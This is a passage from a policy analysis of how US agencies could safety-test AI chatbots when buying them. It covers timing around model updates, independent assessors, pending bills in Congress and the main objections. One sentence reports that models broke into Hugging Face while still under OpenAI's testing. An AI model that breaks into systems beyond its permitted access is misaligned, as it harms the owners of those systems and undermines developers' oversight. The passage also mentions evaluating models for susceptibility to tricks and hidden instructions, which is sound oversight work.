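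If this check fails under OMB's present rules, the most likely reason is that the office decided the use isn't high-impact. A trigger based on access would be harder to avoid, because whether a chatbot can open someone's mailbox is a matter of fact. Offices would still be tempted to connect a tool as an experiment and ask for approval later.

### When the vendor changes the model

After the first test, a tester could rerun the automated part on every new version of the model. This might take a day or two and cost little, because the questions already exist. A large change would require a new two- or six-week test, in line with the access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose.

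GSA's language model clause already lets an agency run such tests and suspend a model that does badly. But FedRAMP lets a provider report a new model after adding it. To test a new model before it is used, an agency would need a contract term that requires advance notice, or a setting that keeps new models off until an administrator approves them.

### A new model in March 2027

Suppose the benefits office uses a FedRAMP-certified chatbot under a contract that includes GSA's clause. The vendor is about to release a new major version and has volunteered the model for the federal preview of up to 30 days under Executive Order 14409.

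If the government takes the full 30 days, beginning on 16 January 2027, the vendor gives the model to trusted partners on 15 February and releases it to the public two weeks later, on Monday 1 March. OpenAI left a similar gap with GPT-5.6. If the vendor also adds the model to its federal service on the day of the public release, FedRAMP's rules give it until 15 March to notify agencies.

The finishing dates depend on when the testers can begin. The two durations are the same assumptions as before.

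| Testing starts | Two-week test ends | Six-week test ends |
|---|---|---|
| With the federal preview, 16 January | 30 January | 27 February |
| On public release, 1 March | 15 March | 12 April |
| When the FedRAMP notice is due, 15 March | 29 March | 26 April |

If testers could start with the preview, neither test would delay the office. The short test fits inside the 30 days. The long one would need another 12, so the vendor would have to keep the testers' access open while its partners tried the model. But the preview covers only hacking, so the vendor would have to agree to wider tests.

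If testing starts on 1 March, the office has to choose whether staff use the new model before testing ends. It can wait if the old model still works. If the vendor is retiring that model, the 30-day overlap in GSA's clause could end on 31 March. The short test would be over by then, but the long one would run for another 12 days, during which the office would have to use a partly tested model or none.

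An office that learned of the change only on 15 March would be worse off, because its staff could have been using the new model for four weeks by the time a short test ended, or eight weeks by the time a long one did.

A test could also trigger the clause's seven-day notice requirement. Suppose testers at one laboratory found on 15 March that the new version was much easier to trick, and told the vendor that day. If the change was material, the vendor would have until 22 March to notify each agency whose contract contains the clause, which could be dozens of agencies.

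FedRAMP set the two-month target for new AI services seeking priority, so it would not apply to a model added to a certified service. A service that received priority on 1 March would have until 1 May, which is enough time for a six-week test. An added model gets no such period, although it may differ more from its predecessor than two new services differ from each other.

The office's order and GSA's listing both predate March, so a test at either stage would miss the new model unless the contract required a retest. Holding a new listing or order for a test delays the purchase, while testing before a new use is approved delays only that use. The shared file can grow without interrupting other work, and testing at each change need not interrupt anyone as long as the old version remains available.

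### Who would run a shared test

Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, has proposed that the Defense Department name federally funded research centres, which work mainly for a government sponsor, as outside assessors. Liu's candidates include centres at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

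The centres' main advantage is independence. Their sponsorship agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. This would avoid the conflict of interest that FedRAMP's assessors face. Liu compares the plan to FedRAMP in that the centres would assess the models and federal agencies would make the final decision.

Liu designed the proposal for the classified hacking tests under the executive order. For purchasing, the centres would also have to test for help with chemical weapons, hidden instructions and cheating, and share at least some results with officials who have no security clearance. Because of the restriction on outside work, GSA might also need the Defense Department's cooperation to use the centres. Liu accepts that an extra assessor adds time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts,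 secure buildings and technical staff.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to each hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Because each company hires its own auditor, an agency should treat the auditors' reports with some caution, but it could ask for them in its next order at almost no cost.

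A blueprint on OpenAI's website for a federal framework includes a "procurement gate", which would presumably make safety evidence a condition of selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that this gate, like the blueprint's audits and severe-risk evaluations, relies on methods that do not yet exist. This objection applies most strongly to a single pass mark for all of government. An agency can compare how four chatbots respond to the same 300 requests without first deciding what score would be safe.

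### Testing every advanced model by law

Some lawmakers want advanced models tested whether or not the government buys them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. An older Senate bill would assign the testing to the Energy Department.

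| Proposal | Who would test | What would happen before release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet federal safety standards | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers would need the government's approval | Introduced on 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a model | Revised since July |
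| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Developers would have to submit models for testing | Proposed in 2025 |

The SAFE AI Act, drafted by Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would have government evaluators test models before a company uses them internally and again before release. The earlier test could catch a model like the ones that broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy, a Republican, said developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

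Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act, according to Targeted News Service. The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan House bill whose requirements depended on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An earlier House draft, from June, would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to retain a licensed outside verifier, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

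Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Energy Department scheme. It would cover any developer whose systems crossed a set threshold of computing power, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI.

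These bills support a reasonable case for leaving the purchasing rules unchanged. A model that gives instructions for a nerve agent is as dangerous in a private home as in a benefits office, so a test that protects only federal buyers leaves most of the danger in place. A regulator could compel developers to cooperate, while a contracting officer can only decline to buy. The regulator could also employ a few experts to test each model once, so an agency buying an email assistant would not need its own chemistry expertise.

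This case is persuasive for dangerous capabilities if Congress acts. But according to Hashim and colleagues, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not begin for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models. If the president signed the act on 1 March 2027, most of the tests would start around September 2028. By then the benefits office might have replaced its chatbot's model several times.

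Congress could also pass a weaker law. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, and Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Even under a strong law, the benefits office would still need use-case evaluations to find out whether the chatbot misses appeal deadlines and what happens when someone connects it to the claims database. It would also need a warning when the model changes.

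### Objections to testing in purchasing

FedRAMP's history is good evidence that a central review can cause long delays. In mid-2024 it had a backlog of more than 75 services that agencies had authorised, and it had averaged fewer than 50 authorisations a year over five years, according to FedRAMP (2025). At that rate, the backlog was at least a year and a half of work. An office that had to approve every model could build a similar queue, though it would have far fewer products to examine. A time limit would help. If testers had not finished after six weeks, an agency official could go ahead after signing a statement that the model was untested. The agency should keep that use small, because GCC High became very hard to refuse once several agencies depended on it.

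Good testers are scarce. According to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, the strongest independent work comes from a few small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) described a proposal to raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to $100 million a year and let the centre pay experts more than normal federal salaries.

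But the shortage is mainly a reason not to make every agency do its own testing. If five developers each released four important versions a year, a long test of all 20 would cost about $4.3 million under the earlier cost assumptions. If each of the 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act repeated the work, the total would be about $104 million, slightly more than the whole budget proposed for CAISI.

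Fast-changing models are a harder problem. OpenAI offered agencies GPT-5.5 in late April 2026 and GPT-5.6 on 10 July, so the results of a six-week test that began in late April would have applied to OpenAI's newest federal model for only about a month. This favours short, repeatable tests, with long ones kept for big jumps in capability. It also favours letting agencies stay on a tested version for a few months, although they would still need security fixes during that time.

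A vendor could respond to a demanding test by leaving the federal market. Anthropic accepted the loss of federal business in early 2026 rather than agree to the Pentagon's terms, so a threat to leave would be credible. How likely a vendor is to leave would probably depend on what the testers ask for. Charnock and colleagues note that deep access could expose a developer's secrets and take up its staff's time. A black-box test of a product that the vendor already sells would expose few secrets and take up little staff time. A company that sold its chatbot to agencies for $1 presumably had a strong desire for federal customers, which would make it less likely to leave over such a test.

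Developers could reasonably complain about duplicated reviews. By early 2027, the developer's own auditor, CAISI, the NSA, FedRAMP's assessors and several agencies might all review the same model. A shared file would remove much of this duplication, since an agency could accept an existing test and add only what its own work requires. But agencies should not rely on a single tester, because its mistakes would probably go unnoticed. A second laboratory could repeat a sample of the tests.

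Officials could also use "safety" as a pretext for political decisions. The administration has already ordered agencies to drop Anthropic's models over contract terms, and an official who disliked a company could call its model unsafe without publishing any evidence. A specific finding, such as that the model complied with 12 of 300 disguised requests for weapons help, would be much harder to misuse, particularly if the testers had announced their method beforehand and the vendor could contest the count.

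The risk of political misuse is greatest at the Schedule listing, where one agency could shut a company out of a large part of the federal market. With a shared file, an official who ignored the evidence would affect only their own agency. Liu's separation of assessors from decision-makers would reduce the risk at either point.

### Which points are feasible under present law

The ranking below runs from the easiest to the hardest to use without new legislation.

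1. **The agency's order.** Contracting officers can already ask for test results, compare products and prefer the vendor with better evidence. An agency that wanted the same question in all its larger orders could consider a class deviation. The Department of Commerce (2025) used one to replace 14 purchasing memoranda and adopt the whole rewritten FAR.
2. **Approval of use.** OMB already requires use-case evaluations for high-impact AI, and an agency can extend its own policy to any chatbot with access to mailboxes or records. This ranks below the order because the agency may by then have signed a contract that gives it too little access for testing.
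3. **The shared evidence file.** No law appears to forbid it, and CAISI and GSA have already promised to work together on evaluations. But someone has to pay for the tests, vendors have to agree to sharing, and a named office has to keep the file up to date. It would make the two easier options much more useful, because an officer who asks for evidence gets little if nobody has produced any.
4. **Each model change.** Agencies with GSA's clause can test a new version once they have it. To test it before staff do, they need advance notice that FedRAMP's rules do not provide. They can negotiate this in new orders, but a vendor with an older contract may want something in return.
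5. **The Schedule listing.** GSA could probably make the change through its own acquisition rules. It would first have to decide which results disqualify a model, list products by version, and cover its other government-wide contracts. It would also have to defend each refusal to a vendor whose whole Schedule business might depend on the result.
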